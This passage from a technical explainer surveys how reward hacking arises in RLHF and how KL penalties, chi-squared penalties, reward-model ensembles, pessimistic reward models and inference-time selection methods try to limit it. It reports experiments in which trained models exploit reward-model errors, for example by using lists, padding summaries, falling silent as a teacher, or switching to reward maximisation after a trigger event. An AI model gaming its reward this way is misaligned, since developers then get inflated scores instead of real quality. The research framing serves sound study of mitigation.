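π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The algebra that proved the variational formula then gives, for every π,

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The last term is zero when π = π* and lowers the total otherwise, so π* is the best policy, and the objective's value there is β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derive the same policy with a Lagrange multiplier. Fan assumes that rewards have an upper bound, which keeps Z finite, and notes that practical training algorithms only approximate this optimum.

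In the earlier example, the reference model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and answer B with probability 0.2, and B scores one point higher. Reversing these probabilities was not worthwhile at β = 1. If A scores 0, the best policy at β = 1 gives B with probability 0.40, and the objective's value is 0.295. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives B with probability 0.9998, and the value is 0.84.

### Why the objective is risk-seeking

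The expression β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] is the entropic certainty equivalent with γ = −1/β, and a negative γ means risk-seeking. Suppose the reference model's scores have the same distribution as the opening gamble, which has a mean of 1.4 and was worth 0.81 to a risk-averse person with γ = 0.1. Under the training objective, the same gamble is worth 1.83 when β = 10 and 2.78 when β = 1. The developer gains from variation in the scores because she can train the model towards the better answers.

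*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) separates two KL penalties that other work often combines. One applies to the agent's policy and the other to an imagined change in how its environment behaves. Only the second determines whether the agent plans for favourable or unfavourable events, so a designer can keep an agent near a reference policy and still make it pessimistic about its environment. The equations are easiest to solve when the two penalties have equal weights, but equal weights make the agent risk-seeking, because the policy weight must be positive and a positive environment weight makes the agent optimistic.

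The penalty also doesn't account for uncertainty in the scores. In an earlier example, five reward models gave one answer different scores, averaging 1.4, and all gave a duller answer a score of 1. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and the developer averages the five scores, training at β = 1 raises the disputed answer from 50% to 60%. The increase would be the same if all five models had scored that answer at 1.4.

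### Protection against an opponent who changes the rewards

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, give a more reassuring interpretation of the same objective. For any policy π,

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = min over Δ of E_π[r − Δ], where E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1.

An imaginary opponent subtracts Δ(y) from the score of each answer y, within the limit on the right. The worst choice for the developer is Δ(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which lowers the score most for answers whose probability training has raised the most. In the example with β = 1, the opponent cuts B's score from 1 to 0.295 and raises A's from 0 to 0.295. Either answer then gives the developer 0.295, which is the guaranteed minimum under any change within the limit.

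Under this limit, the opponent cannot lower one answer's score without raising another's, which excludes the change that matters most for reward hacking. Suppose the true scores are 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the reward model's only error is overrating B. The trained policy's true mean is then 0.20, below the supposed minimum of 0.295. In general, the guarantee covers only errors that do not, on average, overstate the scores of the reference model's answers.

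The permitted cut is larger for rarer answers. An answer with reference probability p can lose at most β log(1/p), which is 1.4 points for a one-in-a-million answer when β = 0.1. This makes sense to the extent that the reward model is less reliable on unusual answers. But the limit stays the same however many experts have checked the answer.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, proved a related result for an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices rather than for staying near a reference. They wrote that the resulting policy is not robust for the reward it was trained on. Brekelmans and colleagues attribute such conclusions to using entropy instead of a divergence. An entropy bonus over a finite set of actions is never negative, so the "guaranteed" reward can exceed even the mean reward in training. Replacing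 the bonus with a KL penalty towards uniform choice subtracts a constant, which leaves the best policy unchanged but lowers the guarantee to a level the policy can meet.

A broader guarantee covers any error. If the reward model's score is the true quality V plus an error X, then

E_π[V] ≥ E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β log E_ref[exp(X/β)].

For the overrated answer B, the last term is 0.12, so the guarantee falls to 0.17. If that term is infinite, the developer has no guarantee.

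### Catastrophic Goodhart

The term is infinite at every β if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* what a language model could do in that case. They named the problem after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

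Suppose the chance that a reference answer scores above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, so the mean score is 1.5. The developer picks a high cutoff and makes answers above it more common, leaving the model otherwise unchanged.

| Cutoff | Chance of exceeding it, before | After | Rise in mean score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 |
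| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |

In the last row, the mean score rises a thousandfold, although 999 answers in 1,000 still come from the reference model's usual range. Even at β = 10, the penalty is only 0.34. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high mean score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, such a small divergence can barely raise its mean above the reference model's, so nearly all of the gain in score is error.

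The penalty can work well when errors are light-tailed. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best policy then raises the mean of each by 1/β, so half of the apparent gain is real, and true quality keeps improving as the developer lowers β.

Independence matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average. Those errors are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 then requires either a superb answer, ten standard deviations above average, or a middling one with an error of roughly five standard deviations, which is vastly more common. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore stops improving quality. (Kwa and colleagues put the limiting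 quality at 0. It is actually 1, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors.)

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model did too, but its scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, yet doing so would raise the mean score by less than 0.03.

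These results are from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the reward models developers use now, and this kind of search covers only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Still, the results suggest that heavy tails were not the usual cause of reward hacking. Leo Gao and colleagues had already found in 2023 that true quality falls after enough optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the more likely reason is that errors and quality are not independent.

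A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward, and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is already capped. But the cap can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues point out that a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### The same integral as in control

Neurotic breakdown in the linear regulator also happens because the mean of an exponential becomes infinite. The exponent in control is a cost, so every controller gets an infinitely bad score. Because the exponent in training is a reward, there is always another policy with a higher score, as in the "euphoric breakdown" of risk-seeking controllers.

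An engineer can avoid breakdown by making γ small enough. A developer can avoid it by keeping β above 1 if the chance of a score above t is exp(−t), but no β is large enough if the scores are heavy-tailed. Breakdown is also harder for the developer to notice. The engineer can detect it before building anything, because her equations have no solution, but the developer sees the reward rising and the KL divergence staying low, as she hoped.

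Real scores are finite because a model can produce only finitely many answers of limited length. As with capping the noise in the regulator, the value is then finite but not useful, because it depends on the few most overrated texts.

### Staying close to an imitation

The reference model would be a problem even with an excellent reward model. Developers trust it because it imitates people, but a policy can stay close to the imitator without staying close to the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, point out that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001 because it has too little data to rule it out. If training raises the action's probability to 0.01, the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is only 0.014, but its divergence from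 the people is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues show that this can happen even with an ideal imitator, one that considers every computer program that might describe human behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. A program that predicts people well can be extended with the instruction "after the first occurrence of event E, maximise reward". The original and extended programs make identical predictions until E happens, so data from before E cannot change their relative weight. If the added instruction takes 20 bits, the extended program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ of the original's weight. A policy can therefore switch to maximising reward after E with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × log 2, or about 14. More training data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, and that number falls extremely slowly.

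One experiment tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned more reward when a simulated student's replies were more positive. Mixtral was both the student and the reference model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation. It learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5.

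With a KL budget of 10, an agent can always do something that the reference model would do in only one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Most of the agent's divergence came early, when it started giving empty replies, and continuing them added little. Lengthening the conversations without raising the total budget left empty replies about as common at a budget of 10 and made them more common at 20, even though the average divergence per token fell. Developers should therefore watch the total divergence, because a low figure per token can hide a lasting change in behaviour.

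GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the agents given a budget of 10, and in 89% of comparisons with those given a budget of 20. Falling silent is a mild failure for a teacher, and rewarding positive replies was a crude objective. The experiment also did not test a claim the theory needs, that policies with very high rewards tend to be simple.

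Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of human behaviour that is still plausible. Suppose one plausible model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 1 and 0. The cautious model uses 0.7 and 0, and asks a person for help the remaining 30% of the time. If the true description of human behaviour is among the plausible models, a policy's divergence from this reference is at least as large as its divergence from actual human behaviour. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, this accounts for uncertainty about the imitation, but not about the reward. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model.

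### Chi-squared penalties

Other researchers keep the ordinary reference model and make departures from it more expensive. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²].

It grows much faster than KL divergence when training makes a rare answer common.

| Reference probability of an answer | KL cost of always giving it | Chi-squared cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
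| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 49.5 |
| 1 in 22,026 | 10 | 11,013 |

The main argument for this divergence is that it measures how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to a new policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(mean error under π)² ≤ (1 + 2χ²) × (mean squared error under π_ref).

If the typical error on the reference model's answers is 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.5, the mean error after training is at most 1. A developer can estimate the error on reference answers by collecting more human judgements of those answers. The inequality needs only a finite mean squared error, so it holds for many heavy-tailed errors. The change in the first row of the heavy-tailed example has a KL divergence of 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 50,000.

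In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) apply this to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. They change one line of the method, replacing the logarithm of π/π_ref with the ratio plus its logarithm. If scores range from 0 to 10 and β = 1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to 22,026 times as common as in the reference model, while their penalty limits this to roughly 11 times. They prove that the new method competes with any policy that the preference data cover well, and give an example in which no β lets the original method do comparably well. The best β for their method depends on quantities the developer does not know, so choosing it remains a problem.

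Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend chi-squared divergence for agents too, but measured on the situations an agent reaches rather than the actions it takes. An agent might run one unusual command and then act normally, which barely changes its actions but leaves it in situations the reference agent would never reach for the rest of the task. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF, penalising changes in the situations reached gave higher true reward than penalising changes in actions. Chi-squared penalties also often gave higher true reward than KL penalties and were less sensitive to their coefficient.

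A chi-squared penalty has the opposite weakness to KL. It penalizes a correct proof that the reference model finds once in 22,026 attempts as heavily as equally rare nonsense that the reward model overrates. This may be too restrictive for a developer who wants her model to discover unusual good answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use the same divergence to select answers without further training.

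### Training without the penalty

A developer can also leave out the KL penalty and correct the rewards directly. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) did this in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using a benchmark where a separate "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. Their method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training algorithms. The result does not isolate the effect of dropping the penalty, because the method also guards against errors in the reward model. Wang and colleagues still use the KL divergence, measured during training, to decide how large an error to guard against.

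## Does penalising uncertain rewards in training stop reward hacking?

A KL penalty lowers the score of unusual answers whether or not the reward model scores them correctly. Pessimism lowers an answer's score only to the extent that the score is uncertain, so a developer can still train towards unusual answers she has good reason to trust. In experiments, pessimism has often reduced reward hacking but not eliminated it, mainly because several reward models can give an answer the same wrong score.

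### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The theory comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a developer trains a policy on a fixed set of past data and cannot test new actions. RLHF with a fixed set of human comparisons is similar.

Suppose a decision-maker has tried one option 100 times and each of 20 others once. The first option's true mean payoff is 1, the others' is 0, and single payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The best of the 20 single trials pays 1.87 on average, so if she picks the option with the highest estimate, she picks a worthless one about 96% of the time. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the highest one is usually too high. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this a spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, because the same data determine both her choice and the error in its estimate.

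Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from each estimate before choosing. With a penalty of three standard errors, the first option loses 0.3 and the others lose 3, and she picks the first option 99.8% of the time. If every penalty is at least as large as the error it covers, then

true value of her choice ≥ its estimate − its penalty
≥ best option's estimate − best option's penalty
≥ best option's true value − 2 × best option's penalty.

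She therefore loses at most 0.6, however badly the data cover the other 20 options. In a problem with many steps, Jin and colleagues subtract the penalty at each stage of dynamic programming. The loss is then at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's path.

The guarantee is weak if the data barely cover the best option. If she had tried that option only once, the bound would be 6. Jin and colleagues prove that no method can do much better for a class of problems with linear structure.

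The guarantee also fails if the penalty is smaller than the error. If a faulty meter adds 2 to every recorded payoff of one option, 100 trials shrink the standard error to 0.1, but the estimate is still about 2 too high. Jin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the data come from the same problem the policy will face. A reward model trained on biased human judgements violates that assumption.

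### Reward-model ensembles

A language model can give too many different answers for a developer to count trials of each one. In 2023, two groups instead measured uncertainty by how much the scores differed within an ensemble, a set of reward models trained for the same task. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, compared three rules for combining the models' scores. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, in which four models score an answer at 3 and a fifth scores it at −5, while all five score a duller answer at 1.

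| Rule | Combined score | Disputed answer | Duller answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average score | 1.4 | 1 |
| Worst case | lowest score | −5 | 1 |
| Variance-penalised (λ = 0.1) | average − λ × variance | 0.38 | 1 |

Only the mean rule prefers the disputed answer. The variance rule prefers it too if λ is below 0.04.

Coste and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", measure of quality. They used this model to label pairs of answers, then flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat single reward models, by up to about 75% in final gold score. With noisy labels, the mean rule still lost some of its gains at large N, but the two pessimistic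 rules did not.

When the language model was trained with PPO instead, the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented the remaining decline without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and this larger penalty noticeably reduced performance.

The ensemble helped because its members disagreed about the answers that training exploited. During training with noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold under the mean rule but only about 20% under the variance rule. The experiment could not test for biases that human judges share, because the gold model's scores were correct by definition.

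### Hacks that every member rewards

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and tried harder to make the ensemble members differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, giving 25 for each task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretrained models with ensembles whose members shared one.

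The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining usually disagreed about which of 16 answers was best. For summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N sampling beat the imitation-trained model in 85.3% of comparisons with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. These ensembles averaged their members' rewards, which usually worked as well as any other rule, so pessimism added little to the benefit of averaging.

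The ensembles did not prevent several kinds of reward hacking:

- An assistant trained to be helpful gave about half its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of answers in the preference data.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

In each case all five members rewarded the change, so neither the worst-case rule nor the variance rule would have penalised it much. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers that are hard to classify but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model extended that preference to lengths the data did not cover.

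### One formula for the three rules

In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues derived the three rules from a single objective. They treat the true reward r of a given answer as uncertain and apply multiplier preferences with γ = 1/β, so the answer's pessimistic score is its entropic risk:

−β log E[ exp(−r/β) ].

The pessimistic score takes an expectation over possible rewards for one answer, whereas the standard training objective, β log E_ref[exp(r/β)], takes one over answers. A developer who trains on the pessimistic score is therefore risk-averse about which reward model to believe, but still gains from variation in quality between answers. In the example with a disputed and a duller answer, training at β = 1 on the average score raises the disputed answer's probability from 50% to 60%, while training on the pessimistic score instead lowers it to about 1%.

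The formula approaches the mean rule as β grows and the worst-case rule as β approaches zero. If the reward is Gaussian, it equals the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues illustrate the non-Gaussian case with ten reward models. Eight give a suspect answer a high score, say 3, and two flag it with a low score, say −5.

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
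| 10 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 1 | −3.39 | −3.72 |
| 0.5 | −4.20 | −8.84 |
| 0.1 | −4.84 | −49.8 |

For any β below 0.8, the variance rule scores the answer below −5, the lowest score any member gave it, so no weighted average of the ten scores could be that low.

The developer still has to decide how pessimistic to be. The formula removes λ as a free parameter only because Hahami and colleagues use the same β for pessimism about rewards and for the KL penalty in training. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal, and the difference can be large. Coste and colleagues ran the variance rule with λ = 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.01, for which the formula would set λ to 50.

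She also has to estimate the uncertainty from very few reward models. With five models and Gaussian scores, the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%, and she would need about 200 models to reduce this to 10%. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because the terms it leaves out are even harder to estimate. A small ensemble can also miss the uncertainty completely. If one in five independently trained reward models would flag the suspect answer, there is a 33% chance that no model in an ensemble of five flags it, in which case all three rules score it at 3.

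The paper derives its formula but reports no experiments. The formula is useful only if the reward distribution is calibrated, meaning its spread matches how wrong the scores tend to be. Standard reward-model training makes calibration harder, because it gives the same label to an answer preferred by 51% of people and one preferred by 99%.

### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, avoid estimating uncertainty for each answer. They start with an ordinary reward model and use it to pick the highest-scoring of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. They then train the reward model to give these answers lower scores relative to ordinary answers, while still requiring it to predict the human preferences in the data. Repeating this lowers the score of any answer the reward model scores highly, unless doing so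 would contradict those preferences.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries, using language models with 1 billion parameters. Another language model, Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The table gives win rates after PPO training, with the KL divergence from the reference model in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
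|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking and the pessimistic one did not. This is good evidence that a language model can move far from its reference without getting worse. The evidence that moving further makes the model better is weak, because the pessimistic method scored 40.8%, barely above the 40.2% from ordinary training with a KL penalty. Imitation alone scored 25.6%, direct preference optimisation 38.8%, and Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method 39.2%. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and the best alternative 95.0%.

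Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N sampling with their reward model performs nearly as well as with any other reward model, provided the preference data are plentiful and cover the answers the other model would select. The theorem does not cover their PPO result. A best-of-64 policy has a KL divergence of at most about 3.2 from the model it samples, whereas PPO took the language model to 114, far beyond anything in the reward model's training.

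The theorem also assumes that the class of reward models being searched includes one that gives the true reward. If people's judgements are biased towards long summaries, a pessimistic reward model must reproduce that bias to fit the data. But it can lower the scores of summaries much longer than any in the data, which the members of an ensemble may all overrate.

### Penalising regret instead

Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward model did worse when they added a KL penalty, which suggests the combination was too cautious. Wang and colleagues try to reduce excess caution by having the developer minimise her largest regret rather than maximise her worst-case reward. In both approaches, an opponent may change the scores of a prompt's answers by a total of δ.

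Suppose three answers score 3, 2 and 0. The table gives the probabilities that each approach assigns to them.

| Budget δ | Highest worst-case reward | Smallest worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |
| 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.56, 0.39, 0.06 |

An opponent who wants to lower the reward cuts the score of the most probable answer, so the developer spreads the probability evenly. At δ = 6 she ignores the scores. An opponent who wants to increase her regret raises the score of an answer she has given little probability, so she gives some probability to answers that score nearly as well as the best one but still favours the best one.

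Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret method gives at least as much true reward as the worst-case method. But in that case caution is unnecessary, and always giving the top-ranked answer would be better still. The theorem doesn't cover incorrect rankings, so an experiment is needed to show whether the regret method protects against them.

The language model had 0.5 billion parameters and was trained on prompts from a dialogue dataset, using a reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The results are gold-model scores rather than win rates. The table gives each method's highest gain over the starting model, averaged over five runs.

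| Method | Peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| Regret method | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalised | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Both ensembles did worse than plain PPO, the opposite of what Coste and colleagues found. The worst-case method did worst of all, so pessimism can do more harm than the hacking it prevents. The regret method's lead also depends on how it is implemented, since a simpler version that gives the whole regret adjustment to one sampled answer reached only 1.17.

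The regret method did not stop reward hacking either. Wang and colleagues note that every method can deteriorate once the language model has drifted too far. Their method also used information the reward model lacked. They set the initial δ by comparing the reward model's scores with the gold model's on a small set of answers, and chose other settings by their gold scores on validation data. A developer without a gold model would need human judgements instead.

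### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

A penalty can correct a score only if it contains information that the score lacks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that an ensemble's scores contain no information about the errors its members share. Suppose all five reward models in an ensemble give lists 2 points more than equally informative paragraphs. Lists might be 2 points better, or all five models might overrate them by 2. The scores and the disagreement between them are identical in both cases.

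Partly shared errors mislead the variance rule too. If each of J members has an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average score's error = 1/J + (1 − 1/J)ρ

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J)(1 − ρ),

where disagreement is the variance between members' scores for the same answer. For five members:

| Correlation ρ | Disagreement | Variance of the average score's error |
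|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

As the reward models' errors become more alike, their average score becomes less reliable, but the variance rule penalises it less. Adding more models to the ensemble barely helps. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five models to 100 lowers the error variance of the average only from 0.60 to 0.505 times that of a single model, so averaging all 100 is about as reliable as averaging two independent models.

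To detect an error shared by every member of the ensemble, a developer needs outside evidence, such as new human judgements of the trained model's current answers. Afrin and Shihab show that one stronger judge is not enough to measure the error, because random noise in that judge's scores can't be distinguished from a shared error. Two outside judges would be enough if their errors were independent of each other and of the ensemble's. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing an exact checker with a separate language-model judge, which is practical for mathematics and code but not for most essays or advice.

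## Can caution be added when a model answers?

A developer who samples several answers to a prompt can also be cautious in choosing among them, without retraining the language model. Best-of-N samples N answers and always picks the one that the reward model scores highest, so its only safeguard is a small N. Researchers have proposed choosing N more carefully, favoring high-scoring answers less strongly, and lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers. In experiments, these methods limit the damage from a weak reward model but often help little when the reward model is good.

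### Why more samples eventually hurt

Suppose a reward model ranks 99% of the reference model's answers correctly but gives its highest scores to the other 1%, which have zero quality. Let the quality of each correctly ranked answer equal its percentile in the ranking, from 0 to 0.99. The average quality under best-of-N is then N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1).

| N | Chance of returning a worthless answer | Average quality |
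|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.01 |

The first few samples help the developer avoid mediocre answers. Later samples add little quality but keep raising the chance of including a worthless answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the prize.

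The paper's main theorem is that average quality changes direction at most once as N, the number of sampled answers, grows. The theorem applies when increasing N steadily shifts probability towards higher-scoring answers. Best-of-N meets this condition because it returns an answer at score percentile u with density N × u^(N−1). Average quality improves and then declines if quality rises with the score among the lowest-scoring answers and falls with it among the highest-scoring. Average quality can also keep improving, decline from the start, or decline and then improve, so reward hacking is not inevitable, contrary to the theorem's title.

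The theorem is too broad as stated, because it lets quality depend on the score in any bounded way. Suppose the good answers are those with scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. The chance that best-of-N returns a good answer then rises to 61% at N = 3, falls to 5% at N = 50 and rises again to 63% at N = 1,000. The conclusion holds if quality rises with the score up to some percentile and falls after it, as in the usual account of reward hacking.

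### Finding the peak

Khalaf and colleagues use this result in HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing N. The developer first collects a set of answers with both reward-model scores and measurements of true quality, perhaps from a stronger but more expensive model. She converts the scores to percentiles and finds the N at which average quality stops rising, which solves

∫ quality(u) × (1 + N log u) × u^(N−1) du = 0.

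In the example the solution is 9.5, and N = 9 and N = 10 are equally good.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N, which keeps N fixed and picks one of the N samples with probability proportional to exp(score/β). A very small β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large one gives a random pick. At the best β, score and quality are uncorrelated among the answers the method returns. A smaller β gives the score more weight and lowers quality.

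In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 answers to one prompt from Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, and made quality fall as the score rose, but only in the top 5% of scores. From about N = 50, tuned soft best-of-N had roughly 10% higher average quality than best-of-N. They also trained small reward models on noisy labels from a gold model, much as Coste and colleagues had done, and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the setting with the highest quality when hacking occurred, and the best setting was to ignore a reward model's scores if it always disagreed with the gold model.

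HedgeTune needs measurements of true quality, but only once. It also chooses one setting for all prompts, although the N at which hacking begins may differ from prompt to prompt.

### Inference-Time Pessimism

Huang and colleagues, in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, argue that the real trouble with best-of-N is that N does two jobs. Raising it makes good answers easier to find but also makes selection greedier. Their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of a better target policy π* has one term for each effect. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

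C/N + √N × ε.

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. C measures coverage, meaning how well the reference model already covers the answers that the target policy gives:

C = E_π*[ π*(y)/π_ref(y) ].

If the target policy gives only good answers, and these make up 1% of the reference model's output, C is 100. C/N falls as N grows because more samples make a good answer more likely. √N × ε grows because the reward model can have a small average error but large errors on rare answers, which are more likely to appear in a larger sample. For example, if a reward model is exactly right on 99% of answers and off by 1 on the rest, ε is 0.1, and best-of-N with N = 100 will probably sample at least one misscored answer.

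With the best N, the bound is proportional to the cube root of Cε², while the lowest bound any method can achieve is proportional to the square root of Cε². With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the cube root is 0.12 and the square root is 0.04.

Huang and colleagues reach the lower figure with a method they call Inference-Time Pessimism. It samples from the policy that maximises

E_π[r] − β χ²(π ‖ π_ref),

using the chi-squared penalty that other researchers have applied in training. The best policy is

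π(y) = π_ref(y) × max( (r(y) − c)/β, 0 ),

where the cutoff c makes the probabilities add to one. An answer's weight therefore grows in a straight line with its score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The method has three steps:

1. Sample N answers, score them, and find the c at which their weights average 1.
2. Go through a second batch of N answers, accepting each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight, (1 − c)/β.
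3. Return the first accepted answer, or one further sample if the method accepts none.

(In their experiments, Huang and colleagues reused the first batch in the second step to save computation.) Suppose the reference model gives four kinds of answers equally often. The table shows how often the chi-squared policy returns each.

| β | Score 1.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
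| 0.05 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 35% | 30% | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Under this policy, no answer can become more than 1 + 1/β times as common as in the reference model, which is 11 times at β = 0.1. This limit is why more samples do little harm. In the example with 1% worthless answers, the method returns a worthless answer about 4% of the time at β = 0.1, even with unlimited samples. The limit also means the method needs only about 1/β samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Applying the same procedure to the KL-penalised policy could take exp(1/β) samples, or 22,026 at β = 0.1.

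The guarantee, again without constants, is that the shortfall is at most

√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

for any large enough N. Quality can still decline as N grows if it starts out better than this bound, but it cannot fall below the level that the bound guarantees. The developer also still has to choose β. The ideal value is ε/√C, and she usually knows neither number. In the example with worthless answers, average quality with plenty of samples is 0.81 at β = 0.1, 0.84 at β = 0.03 and 0.59 at β = 0.001.

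Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (primary-school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and MATH (competition problems). The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to single answers from the language model Phi-3-Mini, with Inference-Time Pessimism before the slash and best-of-N with 8,192 samples after it.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
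|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

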